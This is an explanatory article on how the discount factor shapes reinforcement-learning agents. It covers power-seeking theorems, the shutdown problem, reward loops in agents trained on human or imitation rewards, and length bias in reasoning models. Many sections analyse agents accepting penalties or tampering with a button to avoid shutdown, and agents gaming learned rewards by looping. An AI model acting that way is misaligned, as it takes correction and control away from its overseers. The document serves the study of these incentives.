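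They then ask how often an optimal policy chooses the action that keeps more options open. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action "tends to be optimal" if it is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative. They prove that, for every γ from 0 to 1, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal if the futures available after it include a relabelled copy of those available after the other action, and if the agent can reach the states in those futures only by choosing between the two actions. The copy must also match in timing, and they describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

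Their broader result applies at γ = 1, where they judge policies by average reward per step. Rewards collected before the agent enters its final loop of states no longer matter, so only the loops it can reach affect the choice. If the agent can reach at least two states where it could remain forever, then for any one of them, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among states make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up there. A switched-off agent is in a state of this kind, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. The shutdown state gets a reward like any other state here, whereas the usual convention sets its reward to zero. In Pac-Man, if going left means immediate death, going right is average-optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them do not resemble the game's score.

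The paper proves less for γ close to but below 1. A state's power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. This doesn't establish that the action is optimal, and the paper leaves the connection between power and optimality at γ ≈ 1 to future work. It also conjectures that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

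A small fork makes the effect of γ concrete. Suppose an agent can shut down, and then receive the shutdown state's reward forever, or pass through one intermediate state and settle in whichever of nine other states it likes best. Each state again has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Carrying on is optimal when

(1−γ) × (intermediate reward) + γ × (best of the nine) > (shutdown reward).

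The intermediate reward averages 0.5 and the best of the nine averages 0.9. The shutdown reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below the left-hand side equals the left-hand side's average, 0.5 + 0.4γ. Carrying on is therefore optimal for 50% of reward functions at γ = 0, 70% at γ = 0.5, 86% at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 1. At γ = 0, the number of states beyond the next one makes no difference.

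Distance weakens the incentive further. If ten intermediate states stand between the agent and the nine options, the probability becomes 0.5 + 0.4γ¹⁰. This is 86% at γ = 0.99 but only 64% at γ = 0.9. An agent with a low γ may still avoid shutdown because the next few rewards are better elsewhere, but it has little reason to do so for options it can use only much later.

The main criticism of applying these theorems to trained systems is that they count possible reward functions, while a real system comes out of a particular training process. Designers choose rewards for a purpose rather than at random, so a proof that most rearrangements favour staying switched on doesn't give the probability that a chosen reward does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, while learned policies in complex environments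 are rarely optimal. They reply that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that avoids the bad incentives, which is reasonable but isn't part of the proof.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the power-seeking theorems beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures whose behaviour can be redirected by changing their parameters. He argues that useful training processes often have this property. This answers the objection that real agents are not optimal. The objection about counting largely remains, because the extended theorems still concern the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking, and a training process need not sample those settings evenly.

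## When does an agent prefer to end an episode, and when to prolong it?

An episode can end when the agent is switched off, when it wins a game, or when a robot finishes its shift by docking at a charger. If the agent has some control over the ending, it has to weigh the reward it would collect by continuing against the reward it gets for stopping.

Suppose the agent receives the same reward c at every step while the episode lasts, called a living reward, and a terminal reward R once, on leaving. After that it receives nothing. An agent that leaves after n steps collects c at steps 0 to n−1 and R at step n, so its return is

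c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿR = c/(1−γ) + γⁿ(R − c/(1−γ)).

Suppose an agent receives a reward of c for each step it stays and R when it leaves. Leaving after n steps is then worth c/(1−γ) + γⁿ[R − c/(1−γ)], where c/(1−γ) is the value of staying forever. The bracket is the difference between receiving R now and staying forever, and n affects only how much γⁿ shrinks that difference. If R is greater than c/(1−γ), the agent should leave at once, because waiting shrinks the gain from leaving. If R is smaller, the agent should never leave. Leaving after a delay is never better than both leaving at once and staying forever.

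The two are equal when R = c/(1−γ), so the indifference point is

γ = 1 − c/R.

With a living reward of c = 1 per step and a terminal reward of R = 10, the indifference point is γ = 0.9. At that value the agent has a typical lifetime of 1/(1−γ) = 10 steps, so it collects ten living rewards of 1, which match the terminal reward of 10. It prefers to prolong the episode if γ is higher and to end it if γ is lower. With c = −1 and R = −10, the indifference point is again 0.9, but the agent prefers to end the episode if γ is higher and to prolong it if γ is lower.

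| γ | Staying forever at +1 per step | Best choice if leaving pays +10 | Staying forever at −1 per step | Best choice if leaving pays −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | leave | −2 | stay |
| 0.8 | 5 | leave | −5 | stay |
| 0.9 | 10 | either | −10 | either |
| 0.95 | 20 | stay | −20 | leave |
| 0.99 | 100 | stay | −100 | leave |

A higher γ gives more weight to future living rewards, which makes staying more attractive if they are positive and less attractive if they are negative. The agent with γ = 0.8 in the last two columns accepts an endless series of small penalties because their discounted total is only half as large as a single penalty of 10.

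The discount factor can change the decision only if c and R have the same sign and R is the larger in size. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the cases are:

| Living reward c | Terminal reward R | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| positive | zero or negative | stay at every γ |
| positive | positive, at most c | stay at every γ |
| positive | greater than c | leave below 1 − c/R, stay above |
| negative | zero or positive | leave at every γ |
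| negative | negative, at least c | leave at every γ |
| negative | less than c | stay below 1 − c/R, leave above |
| zero | positive | leave at every γ |
| zero | negative | stay at every γ |

A designer who wants the same behaviour at every γ can use this table to choose R. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends a lower value for the terminal state when rewards are positive and the agent should avoid that state, and a higher value when rewards are negative and the agent should reach it quickly. In the present setting, any R below c is low enough in the first case and any R above c is high enough in the second, so a terminal reward of zero works in both.

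If the agent gets c on every step of the walk to the exit, the distance doesn't affect whether leaving beats staying forever. Leaving is better whenever the exit reward exceeds c/(1 − γ), the return from staying forever. An agent that earns 1 per step should therefore head for an exit worth 10 if γ is below 0.9, whether the exit is adjacent or 100 steps away.

### When nothing happens until the end

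When c = 0, the return is γⁿR, so timing matters only because of discounting. As in the earlier example with a reward or penalty of 10, any γ below 1 makes the agent hurry to a reward and put off a penalty. With γ = 1, the agent is indifferent to when it leaves, but it still cares whether it leaves, because it gets R if it does and 0 if it never does.

In an exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, worked in *Exercise Solutions*, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 at every other step, so the return is −1 multiplied by γ once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a fall 100 steps away counts as −0.37 and a fall 500 steps away as −0.007, so the agent gains by keeping the pole up longer. With γ = 1, a fall counts as −1 whenever it happens, so an agent that is bound to drop the pole eventually has no reason to delay the fall.

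If chance affects when the fall happens, different values of γ below 1 can also favour different policies. Suppose one policy always leads to a fall at step 10, while another leads to a fall at step 2 half the time and to no fall otherwise. Their values are −γ¹⁰ and −γ²/2, which are equal when γ⁸ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.917. The first policy is better below this threshold and the second is better above it, because a higher γ gives more weight to the chance of never falling.

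### Deadlines and accidental endings

Most real episodes cannot go on forever. If the agent that earns 1 per step must stop after 20 steps, but can still take the exit worth 10 on the last of them, it is still indifferent between staying and leaving at a discount factor of 0.9. With a higher discount factor, it stays until the last step and then takes the exit.

A deadline matters more if the episode ends there with no terminal reward, because the agent can then avoid an exit penalty by waiting. Take the agent that loses 1 per step and can leave early only by accepting −10. With a limit of 20 steps, the discounted loss from waiting is (1−γ²⁰)/(1−γ), which reaches 10 at γ ≈ 0.918. The agent therefore accepts the −10 only when γ is above 0.918, compared with 0.9 when there is no limit. With a limit of 10 steps, waiting loses at most 10, so no agent with γ below 1 should accept the −10.

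The risk of an accident has a similar effect. If the agent that earns 1 per step has a probability p of losing all future reward after each step, staying is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)), and the indifference point for an exit worth 10 becomes γ = 0.9/(1−p). With p = 5%, this is about 0.947. With p = 10% or more, the agent should take the 10 at every γ below 1, because staying would earn at most 10 on average even without discounting.

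### A bad exit nearby and a good one far away

An agent with two exits can change its mind twice as γ rises. Suppose it can leave at once with a reward of −4, or walk for 20 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, to an exit that pays 17. Walking is worth

−(1−γ²⁰)/(1−γ) + 17γ²⁰.

| γ | Penalties on the walk | Prize at the end | Walk in total | Best choice (bad exit: −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 | walk |
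| 0.7 | −3.33 | 0.01 | −3.32 | walk |
| 0.9 | −8.78 | 2.07 | −6.72 | bad exit |
| 0.95 | −12.83 | 6.09 | −6.74 | bad exit |
| 0.99 | −18.21 | 13.90 | −4.30 | bad exit |
| 0.995 | −19.08 | 15.38 | −3.70 | walk |
| 1 | −20 | 17 | −3 | walk |

The agent takes the bad exit when the discount factor is between γ ≈ 0.755 and γ ≈ 0.993, and walks when it is lower or higher. At those two values, the agent is indifferent between the two options.

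Both the very impatient agent and the very patient one walk to the prize, but for different reasons. At γ = 0.7 the prize is worth only about a hundredth of a point. The agent walks because the bad exit would take 4 points immediately, while the penalties on the walk arrive one at a time and the later ones are heavily discounted. Even an endless series of them would total only −3.33 after discounting. If the far exit gave no reward, the lower indifference point would barely move, from 0.755 to 0.751. At γ = 0.995 the prize offsets most of the penalties, and the agent walks to collect it.

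The agent never does better by avoiding both exits, because a prize of 17 is better than an endless run of penalties at any γ. It also should not turn back to the bad exit partway through the walk. As the agent gets closer to the prize, fewer penalties remain and γ shrinks the prize less, so an agent that was right to set out has more reason to continue.

Watching an agent walk is therefore not enough to tell whether it is patient. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 makes the agent quit with a loss of 4, although walking has the better undiscounted total, −3. A designer who expected a higher γ to produce more walking might mistake this for a bug. Even γ = 0.99, a common setting, is slightly too low to make the agent walk again.

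### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer might expect that adding the same number to every reward would leave behaviour unchanged, since it raises good and bad outcomes equally. This is true if the task never ends. Adding c to every reward then adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, and their ranking stays the same. In an episode with T rewards, the addition is

c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ),

which depends on T. At γ = 0.9 and c = 1, it adds 4.1 to a 5-step episode, 6.5 to a 10-step episode and 9.9 to a 50-step one. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

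An agent that loses 1 per step and gets 10 for leaving should leave at once, whatever the value of γ. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the agent earns 1 per step and gets 12 for leaving. It should then leave at once only if γ is below 11/12, or about 0.917, while a more far-sighted agent should stay in the episode forever.

The discount factor also limits how much the constant c can change the difference in return between two long episodes. With c = 1, the constant adds 50 more return to a 100-step episode than to a 50-step one at γ = 1, but only about 0.05 more at γ = 0.9.

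The asymmetry comes from the convention that an absorbing state gives zero reward. If the designer added c there as well, the agent would keep receiving it after the episode ended, so every policy's return would rise by c/(1−γ) and the shift would again leave the optimal policy unchanged. Giving a one-time reward of c/(1−γ) at the end has the same effect, and is a case of potential-based reward shaping.

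Temporal-difference methods update the estimated value of a state using the estimate for the next state. When an episode stops, software libraries generally set that next value to zero. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, argued that this zero biases robots trained with these methods. If ordinary rewards are positive, the zero makes the ending look bad, and the agent avoids it even when it means success. If they are negative, the ending looks good, and the agent seeks it even when it means failure.

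Kobayashi tested this by adding a constant that made all rewards positive or all negative. When the value at the end of an episode was set to zero, as is usual, two learning algorithms balancing a double pendulum reached average returns of 5,501 and 8,662 with positive rewards, but only about 36 each with negative rewards. In a reaching task in the same simulator, positive rewards gave the worse results, which fits his account of agents avoiding a successful ending. His remedy is to lower the estimated value at the end, which raised the pendulum returns with negative rewards to 6,020 and 8,132.

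Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged only in tasks that never end, a condition Kobayashi omits. When every step gives a negative reward and ending the episode gives zero, letting the pendulum fall early can be the optimal policy. Kobayashi treats the low scores as failures of learning, but if this policy is optimal, a better learning algorithm would find it faster.

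A reward function can include a constant that no one chose if a program infers the function from people's comparisons of pieces of behaviour. Adding a constant to the learned function can leave its fit to the comparisons unchanged, so the data do not determine whether ending an episode is desirable. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addresses this by continuing each finished episode in the training data with endless transitions that have zero reward. This gives the learned function a fixed zero point, and in the paper's experiments it brought the highest learned values closer to zero.

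Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, has the same weakness. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses two tiny tasks to expose it. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Whatever γ is, the agent should keep going in the task where every reward is +1 and end the episode in the task where every reward is −1.

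They tested three implementations of a popular method that trains the agent on a learned reward for resembling the expert. Two matched the expert when prolonging the episode was right but did worse than random behaviour when ending it was right. The third succeeded when the episode should end but failed when it should continue. Each would have looked competent on a benchmark that suited its bias. Freire and colleagues attribute this kind of bias to the sign of the learned reward combined with assigning a value of zero to the end of the episode.

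### Fixed length or early finish

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the effect of discounting depends on whether success also ends the episode. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies agents whose goals are conditions on a whole episode, such as reaching a target without ever colliding. An agent gets 1 at the end if the episode met its condition and 0 otherwise.

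If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected return is γᴴ times the probability of success. The factor γᴴ is the same for every policy, so for any γ between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to succeed. Adalat and colleagues prove that when several agents have different goals, discounting also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Discounting just multiplies the gain from such a change by γᴴ.

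If the episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails for good, success at step T is worth γᵀ, so earlier success is worth more. Suppose a quick plan succeeds 80% of the time after 5 steps, and a careful plan succeeds 95% of the time after 50 steps. Their values are 0.8γ⁵ and 0.95γ⁵⁰, which are equal at γ ≈ 0.996. At γ = 0.99 they are 0.76 and 0.57, so the agent prefers the quick plan even though its success rate is 15 percentage points lower. If the episode always ran for 50 steps and gave the reward only at the end, the careful plan would be better at every γ above 0.

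Adalat and colleagues also bound the distortion. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, the discounted return lies between γᴴ times the probability of success and that probability itself. To keep the gap below a chosen size ξ for every policy, it is enough to set

γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H).

With this γ, the policy that maximises the discounted return has a success probability within ξ of the best possible. For H = 50 and ξ = 0.01, the bound requires a γ of at least 0.9998. It allows for the worst case, a policy that always succeeds at the last step, so a much lower γ may be enough for a particular task. The two-plan example needs only 0.996. Since the episodes are finite, a designer who cares only about success can also set γ to 1, as Adalat and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

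### Patience and shutdown

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and an operator will switch it off before the next step unless it accepts a penalty now to prevent this. The rewards from the next step onwards are worth γ/(1−γ) now, so the agent should accept any penalty up to that amount. The limit is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. If accepting the penalty only reduces the chance of shutdown from 50% to 40%, each limit falls to a tenth. An agent that expects to lose 1 per step should accept penalties up to the same limits to be switched off.

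Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves a more general version of this. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of his three theorems concerns patience, which he defines through the agent's preferences without assuming a constant γ. A patient agent accepts less now if it gets enough in return later. The theorem shows that such an agent will, in some cases, give up something early to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and that a more patient agent will give up more.

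Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it prefers discovering 0 facts now and 101 at the next step to discovering 50 now and 0 at the next step, with the same future after that either way. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it is shut down immediately or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. It must then prefer "0 facts, then 101, then shutdown" to "50 facts, then shutdown", so it will give up 50 facts now to stay on for one more step. With a constant discount factor γ, the agent makes this choice whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9, it would give up to 90 facts now for the 101 at the next step.

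The proof needs several assumptions about preferences:

- The other options on offer don't affect how the agent ranks any two outcomes.
- The ranking is transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The ranking is complete. For any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- The agent cares only about how far it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown happens.

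An agent with complete preferences either prefers a future in which it stays on to one in which it shuts down, prefers the shutdown, or is indifferent between them. If it prefers to stay on and is also patient, there is a third future that is worse early, better later and preferable to both. By transitivity, the agent will accept the early loss to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, the same reasoning shows that it will turn down an early gain to be shut down. If it is indifferent, it will do either when the terms are favourable enough.

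This result means we can't assume that the time and resources needed to interfere with the button would deter an agent. Thornley considers making agents impatient by training them on discounted rewards. He finds the idea promising but notes that impatience also makes an agent less useful, since useful work often means giving something up now for a later benefit. The approach works only if tampering with the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law might require that people can interrupt AI agents, also discusses this condition.

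A designer could instead add a penalty for tampering. For the agent that earns 1 per step, a penalty of P is enough only while γ/(1−γ) is below P. A penalty of 1,000 fails once γ exceeds about 0.999, and any fixed penalty fails if γ is close enough to 1. *The Law of Stop* quotes a 2025 proposal that the penalty "should be infinitely larger" than anything at stake in the task. Thornley worries that developers who train an aversion to tampering can't yet tell whether it is strong enough, or whether it covers methods of tampering that never came up in training.

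In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's results don't show it would be hard to shut down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. He disputes the relevance of Thornley's theorem that an agent which prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would like to eat something foul but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, so an agent that receives one should expect less from its future. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to defying the request itself, whereas Thornley's theorem assumes the agent is indifferent to tampering as such.

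In terms of the living reward c, Thorstad's argument about evidence is that a credible warning can make c negative. A higher γ then makes the agent willing to give up more reward to be shut down. But the warning has this effect only if the catastrophe would harm the agent's own goals. An agent rewarded only for discovering facts might learn from the shutdown request that people are worried and still expect to discover more facts by staying on. Thorstad accepts that some agents could be this indifferent to people, but asks for an argument that real ones will be. Thornley argues that it is difficult to build agents that always do what people want, which Thorstad points out is a weaker claim.

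In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where one action shuts it down. For any reward function that makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown no longer optimal if γ is high enough. More such states allow more swaps, and a higher γ increases how many of them have this effect.

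For instance, suppose the shutdown state is one step away and pays 1 per step, a state 11 steps away where the agent can remain pays 0.5 per step, and all other states pay 0. After swapping the rewards of the first two states, shutdown pays 0.5 per step from step 1, and the distant state pays 1 per step from step 11. The distant state is then better only if γ¹⁰ is above 1/2, which requires γ above about 0.933.

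To turn this into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function compatible with good behaviour in training. Thorstad finds this implausible because trained systems carry over what they have learned to similar situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This objection, like the similar one to Turner and colleagues' theorems, does not affect the mathematics of the swap. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption among those they want future work to relax.

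Another response, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adopts, is to give up completeness and require that the agent never try to block a shutdown that the human wants. Thorstad describes a similar experiment in which Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's later work, trained agents in small grids to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. Such an agent collects as many coins as it can in the time it has, but has no preference about how long that is. In tests, the agents came close to the best possible score for each length and chose between the lengths almost at random.

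Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can forgo a lot of reward. In his example, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent does so only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer episode offered a thousand coins. The loss therefore has no upper limit, but it arises only where the agent can change the length of the episode. An agent with a low γ loses out wherever a good reward comes late, even in episodes whose length it cannot change.

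## Do trained agents show these reversals?

The reversals described so far were calculated for agents that have already found the optimal policy. Real agents learn by trial and error and may settle on a worse one. The evidence on what they do comes from agents rewarded by people, agents that imitate an expert, and language models that write out their reasoning before answering.

### Agents rewarded by people

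A person can train an agent by watching it and pressing one key to reward it (+1) or another to punish it (−1). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) studied which discount factor suits such rewards. A program called TAMER learned to predict each person's key presses from the agent's state and action, and they used its predictions as the reward function. They measured task performance separately from reward, by how quickly the agent reached the goal, so an agent could collect more reward and still do worse at the task.

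Earlier projects of this kind had all discounted future rewards heavily, a pattern nobody had pointed out before. Most used a γ between 0 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone's explanation starts with how much reward people give. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts. So much positive reward makes it likely that the rewards around some loop of states add up to more than zero. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. If the episode ends at the goal, an agent that reaches the goal stops collecting reward. At γ = 1, an agent on a positive circuit can collect reward without limit, so no finite reward for reaching the goal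 can make stopping optimal.

With γ just below 1, an agent may still do better by repeating a circuit than by going to the goal. A circuit that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50 at γ = 0.99. By the leave-or-stay formula, a goal reward of 10 exceeds the circuit's return only if γ is below 0.95.

A trainer can create a positive circuit without meaning to. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away from it. For an agent one step from the goal, finishing is worth 1. Stepping back, returning and then finishing is worth −0.5 + γ + γ². The detour is better when γ + γ² > 1.5, which means γ above about 0.823, and an agent that gains from one detour gains even more by repeating it forever. If a step away costs m instead of 0.5, the condition becomes

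γ + γ² > 1 + m.

The agent heads straight for the goal at every γ below 1 only if m is at least 1, meaning that the penalty for a wrong step is at least as large as the reward for a right one. A trainer who praises more strongly than they punish does not meet this condition.

To test the idea, Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 people who had taught an agent the mountain car task, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They froze the models and trained new agents on each at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

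All 19 reward models led to the worst possible final score at γ = 1, with the car failing to arrive in every episode, and 18 did so at γ = 0.99. Yet for all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it probably didn't simply fail to learn. The cars trained at γ = 1 also did well early on and then got worse, as expected if they had found the circuits during training. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and all five were going round in loops.

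The reward in this experiment was the same at every γ, but the people had given it to an agent with γ = 0. They had probably adapted to that agent by praising each good move as it happened. Someone training a far-sighted agent might reward it differently.

In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent that was already using the γ being tested. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. It recalculated its values about 40 times per move, which kept its behaviour close to optimal for the reward learned so far. Training stopped once the agent had crossed the grid five times or made 300 moves.

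Success fell steadily as γ rose through 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. The groups had only seven to ten people each, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 in how many agents arrived all five times was too large to put down to chance (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.9 was less certain (p = 0.03), and there was no clear difference between 0 and 0.7 (p = 0.44). Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit, including half of those from people who had mostly punished. (In a later paper Knox and Stone put the share with a circuit at 66.7%, which is the figure their original paper gives for trainers who mostly rewarded.)

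Successful trainers gave relatively more punishment when γ was higher, and one in the γ = 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." The reward therefore differed between groups, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of γ as the mountain car experiment does. It does show that the problem persists even when people can adapt their feedback. Knox and Stone warn that different instructions, key values or learning algorithms might change the results, and that their explanation applies only to tasks that end.

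Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, then removed the ending from the grid experiment by having the goal send the agent straight back to the start, where it could go on earning reward. Performance was generally high at every γ below 1 and didn't depend on γ. In the example with +1 for each step towards the goal, an agent that keeps completing the route earns 1 at every step. No detour can beat that, so completing the route is optimal at every γ.

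High values of γ also had an advantage once the task no longer ended. An agent with γ = 0 learns only which moves its trainer likes, but Knox and Stone found evidence that in this setting a trainer could teach a high-γ agent where the goal was instead of every move towards it, which helped the agent when its surroundings changed.

Making the task continuous helped less when the agent planned less thoroughly. Many learning algorithms update the values of nearby states more often than those of distant ones, and performance fell again with this kind of update, even though the task had no ending. Knox and Stone (2015) brought together six experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and concluded that making a task continuous reduces the problem but only sometimes removes it.

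### Agents that imitate an expert

A reward function learned from demonstrations can have the same fault. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a program called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. The agent's reward depends on D, the probability the discriminator gives to an action being the expert's. Two common choices of reward are −log(1−D) and log D. Both increase as the agent's actions become more like the expert's, but the first is never below the zero reward that usually follows the end of an episode, and the second is never above it.

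*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the resulting faults survival bias and termination bias. To show survival bias, it imagines a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and nothing for any other. Just before the last step, the agent can either finish or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This is the stepping-back example with m = 0, so looping is better when γ + γ² > 1, which means γ above about 0.618. Most training uses a much higher γ, so the optimal policy for this reward copies the expert up to the last step and then loops instead of finishing.

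Termination bias can also depend on γ, as in the earlier choice between a bad exit nearby and a good one far away. Suppose the expert's route to the goal takes ten steps with a reward of −0.4 each, and stepping into lava gives −2 and ends the episode. The agent then gets a higher return by walking to the goal when γ is below about 0.832, and by stepping into the lava when γ is above that.

Jena and colleagues trained agents on five small grid tasks. In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal, and in DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. The other three tasks can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, any of which ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, which counts as success only if it has already opened the red one. DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The table shows how often the trained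 agents succeeded. Each figure is based on 60 test episodes from three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D), never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| −0.69 for every action | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
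| log D − log(1−D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every task. With the negative reward, agents did much better, but not all of their success came from imitating the expert. An agent that received −0.69 for every action, and so learned nothing about the expert, still solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, agents trained on log D had shorter episodes on average than agents trained on the reward that can take either sign, but they opened the right door less often.

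Freire and colleagues also used the two tiny test tasks described earlier to try a method that learns a reward function from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Over 15 training runs, its results ranged from expert level to no better than random. The method compared pieces of equal length and ignored endings. Because every step in each task gives the same reward, all the pieces had equal totals and the comparisons carried no information. Each agent therefore kept its random initial reward function, which sometimes happened to favour the right choice.

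One fix, by Kostrikov and colleagues, is to learn a reward for the absorbing state. They train the discriminator on that state too, so it learns how typical the state is of the expert. If the learned reward there is r per step, ending the episode adds γr/(1−γ) to the return instead of the default zero.

The repair works less well when an episode can end in several ways, because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If r is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, ending the episode adds 49.5, whether the agent has reached the goal or the lava. The reward for taking the right last step hardly matters next to a bonus of that size. Jena and colleagues give this as the reason for the 26% success rate in GoToDoor. They tested their own version of the method with a different kind of learning algorithm from the original, so that change may explain some of the poor performance.

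The paper's own proposal is the reward in the last row, which is positive when the discriminator classifies an action as probably the expert's and negative otherwise. In the idealised case, a wrong action loses as much reward as a right one gains, so m = 1 and looping is not better at any γ below 1. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent from the expert, D is 1/2 and the reward is zero, so the agent gains nothing by lengthening or shortening the episode. The argument assumes that the expert never loops and that the discriminator penalises wrong actions heavily enough. If it rewarded right actions more than it penalised wrong ones, there would again be a γ above which looping is better.

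Jena and colleagues showed that the sign of the reward changes behaviour in the way the calculation predicts for a high γ. They didn't vary γ, so they didn't test the predicted change at γ = 0.618.

### Language models that reason before answering

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it with reinforcement learning, each token is an action. In a common set-up for mathematics, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward at the end, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct response of T tokens therefore has a return of γᵀ⁻¹, so any γ below 1 favours shorter correct responses.

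Responses contain so many tokens that even a slight discount matters. At γ = 0.999, a correct response of 500 tokens is worth 0.61 and one of 1,000 tokens is worth 0.37. At γ = 0.99, the 500-token response is worth less than 0.01. Shorter responses can also make up for lower accuracy. At γ = 0.999, saving 100 tokens per response offsets losing 9.5% of the correct answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, making every response 100 tokens shorter increases the discounted return even if accuracy falls to 82%.

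Most developers avoid this trade-off. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. They describe lowering γ as a simple, largely unexplored way to control length.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, are an exception. They begin with a small example of a risky shortcut. A fast policy finishes at step 2 and succeeds with probability p. A slow policy always succeeds, but it finishes at step 3 with probability 1−q and at step 4 with probability q. With the first step undiscounted, their returns are

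- fast: pγ
- slow: (1−q)γ² + qγ³.

Dividing both by γ shows that they are equal when p = (1−q)γ + qγ². With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this gives γ² + γ = 1.6, or γ ≈ 0.86.

| γ | Fast, right 80% of the time | Slow, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

When γ is below 0.86, the agent gives up certain success to save one or two steps. Ayoub and colleagues add another policy that also always succeeds but takes the longer route more often than the slow policy. The two policies tie at γ = 1, and the added one is worse at every γ between 0 and 1. Discounting can therefore favour the faster of two equally accurate policies, but it can also make a less accurate policy optimal.

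Ayoub and colleagues prove that only the harmless effect remains when γ is close enough to 1. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability P and its successful responses average L tokens. Its discounted return is then approximately

P × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)].

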